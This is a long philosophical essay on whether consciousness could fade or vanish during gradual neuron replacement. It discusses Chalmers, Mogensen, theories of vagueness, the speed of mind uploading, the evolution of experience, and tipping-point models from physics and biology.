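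The heap comes from an old paradox. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so 999,999 grains also make a heap. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and "sorites" comes from the Greek word for heap. The same reasoning works for any word with blurred boundaries, such as "bald" or "old". It also works in reverse, starting from one grain and concluding that a million grains don't make a heap.

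### "One neuron never matters"

Some versions of the replacement argument have this form. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *an argument for personal identity transfer*, is meant to reassure people who reject cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival, because they think a synthetic brain wouldn't be them. It assumes that a brain can lose some number of neurons, *N*, without significant harm, and that replacing neurons leaves the others behaving as before. The patient then can't notice a change, because noticing would alter their behaviour. The essay also assumes that consciousness can observe everything about itself that matters to it, so a change that nobody can notice doesn't count as a change. Therefore, if a mind survives having *kN* neurons replaced, it also survives having *N* more replaced, and by mathematical induction it survives having the whole brain replaced.

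A reader called this "the argument of the beard". Plucking one hair leaves a man with a beard, so by the same reasoning he could pluck them all and still have one. The author answered that a plucked beard gets noticeably thinner, whereas replacement changes no behaviour. The difference is real, but the argument then depends on assuming that consciousness can't change unnoticed. The small steps only ensure that a working mind always remains to notice a change. Without the assumption, many unnoticeable losses could add up to a total loss. The author later accepted part of the criticism, conceding that if a synthetic right half of the brain sends the left half the usual signals, the left half can't tell whether the right is still conscious.

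Chalmers denies that his own argument is a sorites. He says sorites arguments work by ignoring a continuum of cases. He accepts that experience might fade along a continuum, but rejects the faded cases because Joe would be so badly mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that the two arguments differ. If experience could fade to nothing, one neuron could make the difference between the faintest experience and none, so Chalmers doesn't assume that a single neuron never matters.

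But Chalmers does assume that experience either fades or vanishes suddenly. As with the heap, a system in the middle of the series might instead be a *borderline case*, in which it is unclear or indeterminate whether the system has any experience.

### Three accounts of a blurred boundary

Theories of vagueness differ on what a borderline case is. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists three of the most popular. To compare them, suppose that 50 grains clearly don't make a heap, that 150 clearly do, and that the way people use the word doesn't settle any case in between.

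*Supervaluationism* considers every reasonable way of making the word precise. Here there are a hundred of these sharpenings, with the smallest heap set at 51 grains, 52 grains and so on up to 150. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "A hundred grains make a heap" is neither, which is called a *truth-value gap*. On every sharpening, removing some grain destroys the heap, so it is false that one grain never matters. But which grain this is varies between sharpenings, so no grain can truthfully be called the decisive one. Critics find it odd that "some grain is decisive" can be true when "this grain is decisive" is never true.

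Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. One way to measure a sentence's degree of truth is by the share of sharpenings that make it true. On this measure, "this is a heap" is 75 percent true of 125 grains, 50 percent true of 100 and 25 percent true of 75. Removing one grain lowers the figure by one percentage point, so no step makes a big difference. Critics ask what a degree of truth is and what could justify such exact numbers. Both theories also have trouble with the boundary between clear heaps and borderline ones, which seems as blurred as the original boundary.

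*Epistemicists* think that "heap" has a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known recent defender of this view, holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Every sentence about heaps is then true or false, and ordinary logic applies unchanged. The view also implies that, at some point, removing one grain turns a heap into something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters find this hard to believe.

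### Neither fading nor a last conscious case

Mogensen first applies truth-value gaps to the replacement series. He supposes that consciousness is essentially a certain organization of neural tissue, much as water is essentially H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water. Likewise, on this biological theory, chips that performed the same functions as neurons wouldn't produce experience.

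He then identifies the vivid experience of the basketball game with one pattern of activity linking neurons across the whole brain. He takes this picture from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who does not share the biological theory and sees no reason why a computer simulation couldn't be conscious. Any clearly different experience would be a clearly different pattern of brain activity. But replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern and changes only what it runs on, and so whether it counts as *brain* activity. Nobody thinks there is an exact percentage of neurons below which something stops being a brain.

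Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze statue of Aristotle is there, but there is never a bronze statue of anybody else.

Joe, halfway along the series, is in the same position. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. Suppose that the reasonable standards for "brain activity" are spread evenly from requiring 30 percent neurons to requiring 70 percent.

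| Neurons remaining | "Has the original vivid experience" | "Has a dimmer experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | true | false |
| 60% | true on 75% of sharpenings | false |
| 50% | true on 50% of sharpenings | false |
| 40% | true on 25% of sharpenings | false |
| 0% | false | false |

The last column rules out fading as Chalmers describes it, because nobody in the series sees tepid pink. There is no sudden loss either, in the sense that it is not true of any two neighbours that one has the experience and the other lacks it.

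If truth comes in degrees, the claim that Joe has a fully vivid experience gradually becomes less true, but his experience doesn't gradually become less vivid. A value of 0.5 here means it is half true that Joe has a fully vivid experience, whereas in the equation for *H* it meant that a person had a fairly dim one. Mogensen also distinguishes his view from a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks Joe has the same quality of experience as the original person but less of it, in the way that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

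Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red, and he may believe that he is definitely conscious. He is mistaken, but Robot makes a similar mistake, which Chalmers tolerates because his principle covers only conscious beings. No one in this series is both determinately conscious and wrong about what they experience. Chalmers based the principle on observations of conscious beings, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial borderline case that could justify extending it to Joe.

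The statue makes this ingenious way out of Chalmers's dilemma look easier than it is. Someone who knows exactly how much gold and bronze the statue contains has nothing left to find out and only needs to decide what to call it. But whether Joe has a throbbing headache doesn't seem to be a matter of choosing words. Believers in the biological theory can reply that a headache simply is a kind of brain activity, so its boundary is as vague as that of the activity. The reply's credibility depends on whether experience can have borderline cases.

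### The message and the pencil marks

Epistemicists can't avoid the problem this way. If they accept the biological theory, they must say that one particular replacement ends both the brain activity and a vivid experience. Supervaluationists must also accept that some replacement does this, although they can't truthfully single one out. Mogensen thinks neither group should be embarrassed by this.

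He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil again and again, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no sentence on the paper. However faint the writing gets, it describes the same bright yellow socks as long as there is a sentence to read, and nothing after that.

Experiences also have a content, which is how they represent the world, and a vehicle that carries it. Mogensen suggests that replacement degrades only the vehicle. The uniforms look just as bright to each person in the series until there is no vehicle left to carry any content. So a vivid experience can disappear entirely in one small step, without first becoming dim.

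The example also helps explain why Joe wouldn't notice the degradation. As the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1903, if you try to examine your experience of a blue sky, you mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. If people usually learn about their experience through its content, Joe would be badly out of touch with his experience only if he were wrong about the content, and he isn't. Mogensen needs only the claim that people rarely notice anything about the vehicle, or find it difficult to do so.

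This explanation of sudden loss requires no discontinuous physical law. If experience is brain activity, no further law has to connect the two, and the cut-off is just the boundary of what counts as brain activity. But Chalmers thinks a law of nature does connect them, and on his view that law would still have to assign vivid experience to one system and none to its neighbour.

The faint sentence loses its message because nothing replaces the missing graphite, whereas in the replacement series the surgeons' chips take over the neurons' signalling. A closer comparison would be a writer who replaced the graphite with ink, speck by speck, and kept the lines equally dark. At some point the sentence would no longer be in pencil, but anybody could still read about the socks.

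Mogensen can answer that Chalmers's argument starts by supposing that chips can't support experience, and that a missing neuron is then like missing graphite. This is a good answer to the objection that sudden loss is unintelligible. But the example gives no independent reason to think experience resembles the faint sentence rather than the inked one.

### Replacing vision first

Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on replacing neurons in any particular order. Suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision and leave the rest alone. If chips can't support experience, Joe would presumably be blind by then but still hear the crowd. He would be a conscious, rational person who insists that he sees bright red uniforms, and Chalmers's objection would apply again. Vagueness about vision would no longer answer the objection, because no visual neurons would remain.

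Mogensen blocks this with *neural holism*, the view that the parts of a brain-wide pattern produce no experience on their own. Activity that encodes a sound is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that combines information from across the brain. Joe therefore never definitely hears without seeing. If his whole pattern still counts as brain activity, he has the entire original experience, including the red uniforms. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience.

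Ordinary blindness caused by damage to the visual cortex might seem to refute this, because blind people plainly have other experiences. Mogensen replies that the overall pattern in their brains lacks visual information, whereas the silicon visual areas in Joe's brain still supply it.

He derives neural holism from *phenomenal holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the person's total experience at the time. If the total experience is a brain-wide pattern, and the sights and sounds within it are parts of that pattern, neural holism follows. Phenomenal holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one moment seems to belong to a single experience. It also fits global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to brain-wide broadcasts. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object.

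Other people can reject holism more easily. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity might not be available to the processes people use to report or judge their experience. If Lamme is right, healthy people might be wrong about what they see, which weakens Chalmers's case against Joe anyway. Mogensen allows that there may be a way to reject holism without this consequence. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory, although Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections.

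In a working paper from March 2024, Mogensen called his reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his response. This still seems right, because of what holism implies about the chips. Suppose that vision takes up a quarter of the brain and surgeons replace that quarter with silicon. The other three quarters are still neurons, so the whole may clearly count as brain activity. In that case, Joe sees bright red through a visual system made entirely of silicon. If the surgeons go on to replace the areas for hearing and memory, at some point he stops seeing too, though his visual system hasn't changed any further. This result is consistent but awkward for anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience, because it implies that silicon can do so as long as there are enough neurons elsewhere in the head.

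### Can experience have borderline cases?

Many philosophers think there is always a fact about whether someone is having an experience. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers points out that being partly awake is still definitely like something, just as hearing a faint voice is a definite experience. But he thinks there is no fact about whether animals are conscious, because their brains resemble ours to varying extents and our concept of experience doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough. So he rejects degrees of consciousness but accepts indeterminacy, which is the combination Mogensen needs for Joe.

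In *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, Schwitzgebel (2023) makes the most detailed case for borderline experience. He argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. Most people reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to reconcile with most scientific theories of consciousness, because they base it on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information. Mogensen, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith and Schwitzgebel, adds that a sharp line is hard to believe in if minds evolved gradually.

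A defender of the sharp line might compare the start of consciousness to water freezing. Schwitzgebel replies that even freezing has intermediate stages when examined closely. Many of water's properties also change together when it freezes. If consciousness always began this way, memory, attention and behaviour should change abruptly with it, but they don't always do so when people wake up or come round from an anaesthetic. If consciousness instead switches on while little else changes, it is nearly irrelevant to what people do. In Chalmers's series, behaviour never changes, so anyone who thinks experience vanishes there has already accepted something close to this view.

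The line could instead separate no experience from the faintest possible experience. Schwitzgebel doubts that a system as complicated as a brain would ever produce exactly that minimum.

He also considers a case in which many properties differ only in where their cut-offs fall, and exactly one of them is consciousness. If nothing important changes at its cut-off, there is no reason to care about consciousness more than the other properties. An epistemicist who defends Mogensen's sudden loss therefore has to explain why having slightly too few neurons to count as a brain should matter so much.

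The main objection to borderline experience is that nobody can imagine it. Michael Antony argues that to understand a vague word, people must be able to picture a series of cases that runs from one side of its boundary to the other, such as heads with less and less hair. He thinks no such series exists for consciousness, because having a point of view already implies being conscious, and descriptions of the brain rely on a particular theory of what consciousness is. Jonathan Simon argues that a vague term needs a description of a borderline case that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. He thinks no physical description could do this for experience. Familiar examples, such as drifting off to sleep or listening to an ever quieter sound, don't help either, because each is compatible with a sharp cut-off.

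Schwitzgebel thinks the demand to imagine borderline experience is unfair. Imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience, so the test excludes borderline cases from the start. Someone who looked through a filter that showed only clearly bald people would never see a borderline case of baldness, but such cases would still exist. Our concept of consciousness may also be incomplete. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without knowing which unusual cases the words covered, and Antony himself allows that the concept of consciousness may change as science advances. Geoffrey Hall's criticisms of Antony and Simon instead concern the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge.

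This reply seems to defeat the argument from imagination, but it doesn't show that borderline experience exists. The case for it still depends on the claim that experience is, or arises from, something that comes in degrees.

Michael Tye once defended borderline consciousness himself, as Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) notes. In a 2021 book, he found both sides convincing, because consciousness must have borderline cases if it is a physical state of the brain, but he couldn't conceive of any. His solution is that all matter has a basic ingredient of consciousness, which is never borderline, while the arrangement that turns it into a mind can be. This would be little help to a critic of Chalmers, because the chips would also contain the ingredient and they preserve the arrangement, so Robot would probably be conscious.

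Mogensen thinks ruling out borderline experience comes close to begging the question against biological theories, because what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. Someone who is certain that a headache is always either there or not can reason in the other direction and conclude that a headache isn't just brain activity. Schwitzgebel accepts that his own argument can be reversed in the same way.

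## Uploading speed and the evolution of minds

The choice between a sharp cut-off and a blurred boundary also arises in two other arguments from small steps. One is about whether people would survive having their brains replaced, and the other about how experience began during evolution.

### From slow replacement to copying

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to artificial hardware. One method would replace the neurons with chips over weeks or months. Another, called scan-and-copy, would freeze the brain, slice and scan it, and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people think that they would survive the first method but that the second would kill them and create someone else with their memories. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that nobody can reasonably hold both opinions.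 They assume that the new brain supports a mind and ask whose mind it is.

Wiley and Koene assume that every procedure works perfectly and produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then link the two methods through a third, in which a tiny device sits next to each neuron, learns how it behaves, and takes over when somebody flips a master switch. This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, because the new brain is inside the old skull instead of across the room. But each device is still about 10 to 100 microns from its neuron, and over a whole brain these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person would survive a move of microns but not one of metres.

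Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million. Anyone who thinks the slow procedure is safe and the instant one fatal has to explain what happens at the speeds in between. If there is a cut-off, a slightly faster procedure kills the patient even though it produces exactly the same brain. If survival instead declines gradually with speed, some procedures produce a person who is, for example, 70 percent the original and 30 percent someone new, and Wiley and Koene can't make sense of creating 30 percent of a person. They conclude that speed probably makes no difference, since a link between speed and survival would be an extra assumption that no test could confirm. If so, either both methods preserve the person or neither does, and they think both do.

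Another reason many people distrust copying is that a scanner could leave the original person alive. Wiley and Koene answer that a replacement procedure could also be designed to leave the old brain intact. They think one person can branch into two in such cases.

Their argument resembles the paradox of the heap, with "slightly faster never matters" in place of "one grain never matters". They reply that everyone agrees a million grains differ from one, whereas the question here is whether the ends of the series differ at all. That is fair, but it means the small steps give the conclusion little support. The conclusion rests on the claim that there is no good reason to treat the ends differently, and anyone who has such a reason can accept that there is no sharp boundary between them.

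Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives a reason based on ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a few worn parts at each service, you still own the same car after the last original part has gone, but if it scraps all the parts overnight and builds the same model from new ones, you own a different car. Weber explains the difference by *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states bring about its own later states. A new part becomes an old part once it has worked with the others for a while, so old parts do most of the causing at every stage of a slow replacement. In an instant replacement, parts that have never belonged to the object do all of it.

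Weber illustrates the effect of replacement speed with an object of 100 parts in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. Once the process is under way, replacing one part per unit of time leaves 97 old parts, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. On a common view of personal identity, people survive only as long as their brains do, and Weber argues that a brain, like a car, can survive a slow replacement but not an instant one. Philosophers who think any causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough for survival can disagree, because scanning a brain to upload it also provides such a link.

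Weber also uses the appeal to simplicity against Wiley and Koene, arguing that if speed matters for cars and trees, they need to explain why people are an exception. One possible explanation is that whether a rebuilt car is "the same car" seems to depend partly on what we choose to call it, but few patients would accept this about whether they will wake up from an operation. Weber replies that survival seems all-or-nothing because people imagine it from the inside, where they can't picture a borderline case. This makes it rational to prefer slow replacement, which is all Weber claims, but it doesn't show where the danger begins.

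### What a speed limit would need

Weber's example has no threshold. The share of new parts equals the time a part takes to become old divided by the time the whole replacement takes, so the share of old parts falls steadily as the procedure gets faster. Weber suggests that survival is complete above some level and borderline below it, and that the level is vague.

A speed limit also needs a clock, meaning something in the system that takes a certain amount of time. Suppose a tug pulls a boat 100 metres across a lake on an elastic rope. If the tug stops, the boat catches up, closing about 63 percent of the gap in five seconds. While the tug moves steadily, the rope stretches until

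stretch = speed × recovery time.

At 1 metre per second, the rope stretches by 5 metres. If it snaps when stretched by 10 metres, the tug can go no faster than 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, the rope snaps after about five and a half seconds, when the tug has gone 16 metres. The route is the same in every case, and no place on the lake is dangerous.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this *rate-dependent tipping*. The system always has a settled state, but that state moves faster than the system can follow. According to *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021), such a system may have a critical rate of change for the control parameter but no critical level. Ecologists think some ecosystems behave like this. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* describes systems that remain largely unchanged when change is slow but shift to a new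 regime when it is fast.

In one of their examples, Ashwin and colleagues used a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which warming melts ice and the darker surface absorbs more sunlight. They changed how strongly the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature, with the same starting and final values each time. When the rate of change was 0.18 per year, the temperature fell behind its settled state and then returned to it, but at 0.19 it never returned.

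The critical rate can be perfectly sharp. Another of their models is

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*,

where *λ* grows at a constant rate *r*. If *y* stands for *x* + *λ*, this becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *r*. With *μ* equal to 1, *y* has a settled state at −√(1 − *r*) and a tipping point at +√(1 − *r*). They are at −1 and 1 when nothing moves, and at −0.5 and 0.5 when *r* is 0.75. They meet and vanish when *r* reaches 1. This is the fold bifurcation of the vividness model again, with speed as the control parameter. Below the critical rate the system can follow the change for ever, and above it the system eventually breaks away. A system only slightly over the limit breaks away slowly, though, so it can still recover if the change ends in time.

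Systems like these therefore have the non-arbitrary cut-off that Wiley and Koene challenge others to name, since it follows from how quickly the system recovers and how large a disturbance it can withstand. Brains also seem to cope better with slow damage, as Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2015) illustrate with simulations in *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery*. They trained a network with three layers of 500 nodes to produce a certain output, then removed neighbouring nodes from the middle layer while the remaining connections went on learning. They assumed that learning slows when the network makes many errors and almost stops when errors pass a certain limit. Removing 30 nodes at once pushed the errors past that limit and the network couldn't recover, but it did recover when they removed the same 30 one at a time, with pauses in between.

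Patients show a similar pattern. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* reports that the brain recruits distant areas much more efficiently when a tumour grows slowly than after a sudden injury. In *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping*, tumour patients as a group performed no worse cognitively than stroke patients with smaller lesions. But some tissue inside a tumour's outline may still work, so a tumour's size can overstate the damage.

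### When every replacement is perfect

This gives real surgeons a good reason to go slowly. If the chips were slightly wrong, the neurons around them would need time to adjust, and a fast procedure could disable a brain that would have survived a slow one. Wiley and Koene exclude such cases by assuming that every chip does exactly what its neuron did. The remaining neurons then have nothing to adjust to, however quickly the surgeons work.

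A speed limit on perfect replacement would therefore need some other quantity that each chip disturbs and that later recovers. In Weber's example, this is the share of old parts, which recovers as new parts become old. If a chip becomes an old part within a second, only about one part in 86,000 is new at any moment of a one-day replacement, and even a ten-minute replacement would be slow by Weber's standard. If it takes a week, every chip is still new when a one-day replacement ends. Nobody has an estimate of how long a chip takes to become an old part.

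It is hard to see how anybody could measure whether an upload was too fast for the person to survive. A rope's stretch can be measured from its present state, but a perfect chip works the same way in its first second as on its hundredth day, and only its history is different. Weber can reply that history often matters to whether something is the original. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and somebody rebuilt it from the same matter, the result would be a replica. A speed limit for survival is therefore coherent, but it would be unlike the speed limits of lakes and climates, which can be observed when the system suddenly shifts.

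### How experience began

Evolution provides a real and much longer series of small steps. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, starts from the fact that complex traits such as nervous systems evolve gradually. If experience is a product of physical processes, it seems that experience must also have arisen gradually, with stages at which it was partly present.

Some philosophers think experience could not have emerged gradually. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen compare having a subjective point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't. If they are right, experience either began abruptly at some point in the history of life or was always there.

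Godfrey-Smith answers that a point of view can be more or less definite, and that people's intuitions about experience are unreliable. People might once have insisted that a thing is either alive or not. Then biologists learned about viruses, which have some of the capacities of living things but not others, and insisting on a yes-or-no answer became less appealing. He thinks the same could happen with experience.

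He also sketches how the capacities behind experience could have built up. Even single cells sense their surroundings and respond to them. *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, has a nervous system made of four separate nets with different functions. Animals with a left and a right side combined more of what they sensed and did. They also had to distinguish changes in the world from changes caused by their own movements, and even a worm with about 300 neurons has circuits that help with this. In many such animals, patterns of activity that accompany movement spread across the whole brain, and anything the animal senses can alter them there. He thinks such an animal is already something like an experiencing being.

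He presents much of this as a possible history. He also admits that his sense of having explained experience is an intuition, which is weak evidence on its own. His view doesn't imply that plants or bacteria are conscious, just as treating height as a matter of degree doesn't make more people tall. He doesn't rank animals on a single scale from 0 to 1, because they differ in many capacities at once.

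The main alternative is that experience began abruptly. Godfrey-Smith remarks that a sudden switch in experience during smooth biological change looks like dualism, the view that minds are something over and above the physical world. But he allows that the biology itself might have included something like a phase transition. The models of ignition suggest that if evolution slowly strengthened the connections through which neurons excite one another, some animal would have been the first whose brain could ignite. If workspace theory is right about consciousness, experience could have begun with that animal, without any break in the laws of nature. Because animals of one species differ, the share whose brains could ignite might still have risen gradually.

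Chalmers's objection to fading gives no reason to reject Godfrey-Smith's view. Joe is a problem because he is healthy yet insists that his faint experience is vivid. An early worm with faint experience made no claims about it, and its abilities were as limited as its experience. So it is consistent to hold that experience faded in over millions of years but could not fade out as surgeons replace neurons.

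### Was it always there?

*Panpsychists* avoid both a gradual and an abrupt start by holding that mind, or some ingredient of it, is a basic feature of nature. William James thought that a smooth evolution would require some form of experience to have been present from the beginning. The psychologist Max Velmans similarly objects to the proposal that consciousness appeared suddenly in mobile cells with flexible walls. He calls any such sudden appearance a "miracle" and suggests treating consciousness as basic, as physicists treat matter and energy.

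A smooth history doesn't by itself show that experience was always present. A quantity can be absent for a long time and then appear without a jump, as the largest cluster's share of a large random network does when links are added. The continuity argument also needs the premise that experience has no degrees or borderline cases, and some panpsychists defend that premise for this reason. Even with it, experience could have started abruptly unless they can also rule out transitions like ignition. Calling such transitions miracles doesn't rule them out, because physicists can produce jumps in the laboratory from smooth laws.

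In a more modest recent version, *TAMING of the abrupt emergence*, Davoody Beni and Pietarinen (2026) defend only a continuity of mind, which they call loosely panpsychist. They respond to the problem that consciousness seems to emerge too abruptly in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how comprehension emerges from competence. To remove the abruptness, they draw on the biologist Michael Levin's "technological approach to mind everywhere" and recognize many forms of collective intelligence throughout evolution. They hold that their argument applies whether minds arose by natural selection or by design.

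This makes it more plausible that intelligence evolved gradually. Drawing the same conclusion about experience requires a further argument, because a group of cells might solve a problem together without feeling anything. Godfrey-Smith accepts that all cells have simple forms of cognition, but thinks these provide only part of what makes up experience.

### What varies and what stays fixed

The three series differ in ways that matter for any comparison between them.

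| | Neuron replacement | Uploading speed | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | number of chips in the brain | neurons replaced per second | bodies, brains and behaviour |
| What stays fixed | organization and behaviour | the finished brain, atom for atom | the laws of nature |
| What might change suddenly | whether anyone has experiences | whether the original person survives | whether any animal has experiences |

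In the first two series, nobody could detect a sudden change from the outside. Every system in Chalmers's series gives the same answers, and everyone who leaves Wiley and Koene's operating theatre remembers the same life and feels like the original person. Wiley and Koene count this as evidence against a speed limit on uploading. But it follows from how they set up the thought experiment, so it would be true even if there were a limit.

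Evolution holds so little fixed that experience could have left traces if it began suddenly. If it arrived together with a new way of organizing brains, several abilities might have appeared within a short time. The evidence is patchy, because the early animals are extinct and their living relatives have kept evolving since. Godfrey-Smith notes that every animal alive today either has a recognizable nervous system or has none, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved in stages. Someone who looked only at living animals could mistake the missing stages for a jump. Even a real burst of new abilities would be evidence about what brains could do, not necessarily about experience, since people can process a good deal of what they see without being aware of it.

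## What the cases share and whether they apply to neuron replacement

The table below compares neuron replacement with the systems a critic of Chalmers might cite. The last column covers anything an observer could detect, such as a falling vase or a patient who stops answering.

| Case | Control parameter | Response | What the parts do to one another | Jump or steep change? | Hysteresis? | Does behaviour change too? |
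|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | temperature | magnetization | neighbouring spins line up | steep change | no | yes |
| Freezing water | temperature | density | molecules hold one another in a crystal | jump, very slightly rounded | yes | yes |
| Rope | fibres cut | fibres still holding | a broken fibre's load passes to the rest | jump | broken fibres don't mend | yes |
| Random network | links removed | size of largest cluster | nothing | continuous, with a threshold | no | yes |
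| Superconducting grids | temperature | resistance | segments heat one another | jump, if heat spreads far enough | yes | yes |
| Shallow lake | phosphorus | murkiness | plants clear the water, and murky water kills plants | disputed | probably, in Lake Veluwe | yes |
| Yeast | dilution | population density | cells feed one another | jump | two outcomes at the same dilution | yes |
| Gene switch | TMG | gene activity | permease brings in more TMG | jump, or steep change if the loop is weak | yes, where there is a jump | yes |
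| Faint sound | loudness | late brain activity | brain areas excite one another | probably a jump | not known | yes |
| Falling asleep | pressure to sleep | distance from sleep in the EEG | two groups of neurons inhibit each other | fast, but a jump is unproven | not known | yes |
| Anaesthesia | drug concentration | responsiveness | neurons excite and inhibit one another | unsettled | in mice and flies; disputed in people | yes |
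| Neuron replacement | number of chips | experience | exactly what they did before | the point in dispute | not known | no |

### What makes a system jump

In most of the cases with a jump, a change in one part pushes other parts in the same direction. By contrast, removing a link from a random network puts no strain on the remaining links, and the largest cluster shrinks continuously. But mutual influence isn't enough for a jump. The spins in a magnet influence one another, and the bacteria with extra binding sites kept their feedback loop, yet both systems changed continuously.

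A simple calculation explains the difference. Let *x* be the state of a system, such as its magnetization, and *G*(*x*) the state its parts would produce in response to *x*. The system can settle where *G*(*x*) equals *x*. If *G* has a slope of 0.5 there, a small disturbance shrinks to half its size, then a quarter, and dies away. If the slope is above 1, the disturbance grows. A settled state therefore loses stability when the slope reaches 1, and what happens next depends on the distance to the nearest other settled state.

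In a magnet with no magnetization, the slope is *T*c/*T*, which reaches 1 when the magnet cools to *T*c. New settled states then emerge at zero magnetization and move away from it gradually. In a rope, the slope reaches 1 when each broken fibre causes one more to break on average. The only other settled state has no fibres holding, so the vase falls. Water usually freezes before its liquid state loses stability, because a crystal that forms by chance takes it over the barrier between the two states.

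These thresholds have causes. If a rope's fibre strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rope fails when the fraction of fibres cut reaches 1 − 4 × load, which is 36 percent for a load of 0.16, 20 percent for 0.20, and 4 percent for 0.24. Chalmers asked why experience should vanish at 50 percent replacement rather than 25. The load and fibre strengths answer the equivalent question about a rope, so his complaint about arbitrariness is weak as a general objection to thresholds. But an answer for experience would need counterparts to the load and fibre strengths, and nobody has found any.

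### Why replacement can't tip the brain

Feedback loops, settled states and tipping points all depend on how the states of a system's parts affect one another. A functional organization specifies exactly these dependencies. If every chip does what its neuron would have done, the dependencies are the same whether the brain has no chips, fifty billion or a hundred billion.

Functional variables, such as the firing rate of the visual cortex or the strength of ignition, depend only on the organization, the current states and the inputs. Each has the same value in every system in the series, so its graph against the number of chips is a horizontal line. The replacement can't cause any tipping, because it changes nothing that these variables depend on. Joe's brain can still tip for other reasons. For example, if a faint sound gets louder, his brain ignites at the same loudness as the original person's.

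The scientific cases are hard to apply to neuron replacement mainly because, in all of them, the quantity that jumps affects what the system does. If experience vanishes in Chalmers's series, it must depend on something that varies with the number of chips but has no effect on any neuron's signals. For experience to vanish abruptly, something would also have to make the change sudden, such as a feedback loop separate from the one that controls behaviour.

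Critics therefore need to say what this quantity is. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, similarly ask anyone who denies that a simulated brain could be conscious to identify what it lacks. They hold that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organization, a simulation that really has this organization is conscious too. They accept that consciousness might instead depend on biochemistry, electromagnetic fields or metabolism, so their argument doesn't refute biological theories. But their demand is reasonable, and it is harder to meet when the missing quantity must also change suddenly.

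### Chemistry and electric fields

The simplest candidate is the amount of living tissue, which falls by the same tiny amount with each replacement. For it to collapse, the loss of some cells would have to cause the loss of others, as when a rope's load shifts to its remaining strands. This could happen if glia were removed, because neurons can't survive without them, as Cao (2022) notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. But dying neurons stop signalling, so the patient's behaviour would change unless chips took over immediately.

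Electric fields are a more interesting candidate. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that experience depends on both the targeted signals between cells and the large-scale oscillations that an EEG records. The oscillations come largely from ions crossing cell membranes in flows too weak to make a neuron fire. In one experiment he describes, flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. When researchers used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the smaller object more attractive, oscillations at 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with that object's flicker.

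Suppose that chips produce no such field. If the fields of the remaining neurons simply add together, replacing half the neurons halves the field, and there is no jump. The neurons would have to affect one another through the field, for instance by pulling one another into a common rhythm. In a standard model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed, the degree of synchrony can be

√(1 − *K*c/*K*),

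where *K* is the strength of the pull and *K*c the weakest pull that produces any common rhythm. If *K* starts at twice *K*c and falls in proportion to the number of neurons left, synchrony is 0.71 at first, 0.58 when three-quarters of the neurons remain, 0.30 when 55 percent remain, and zero at half. So the rhythm has a threshold but fades through every value on the way. If the oscillators' natural rhythms are spread differently, the model can produce a jump.

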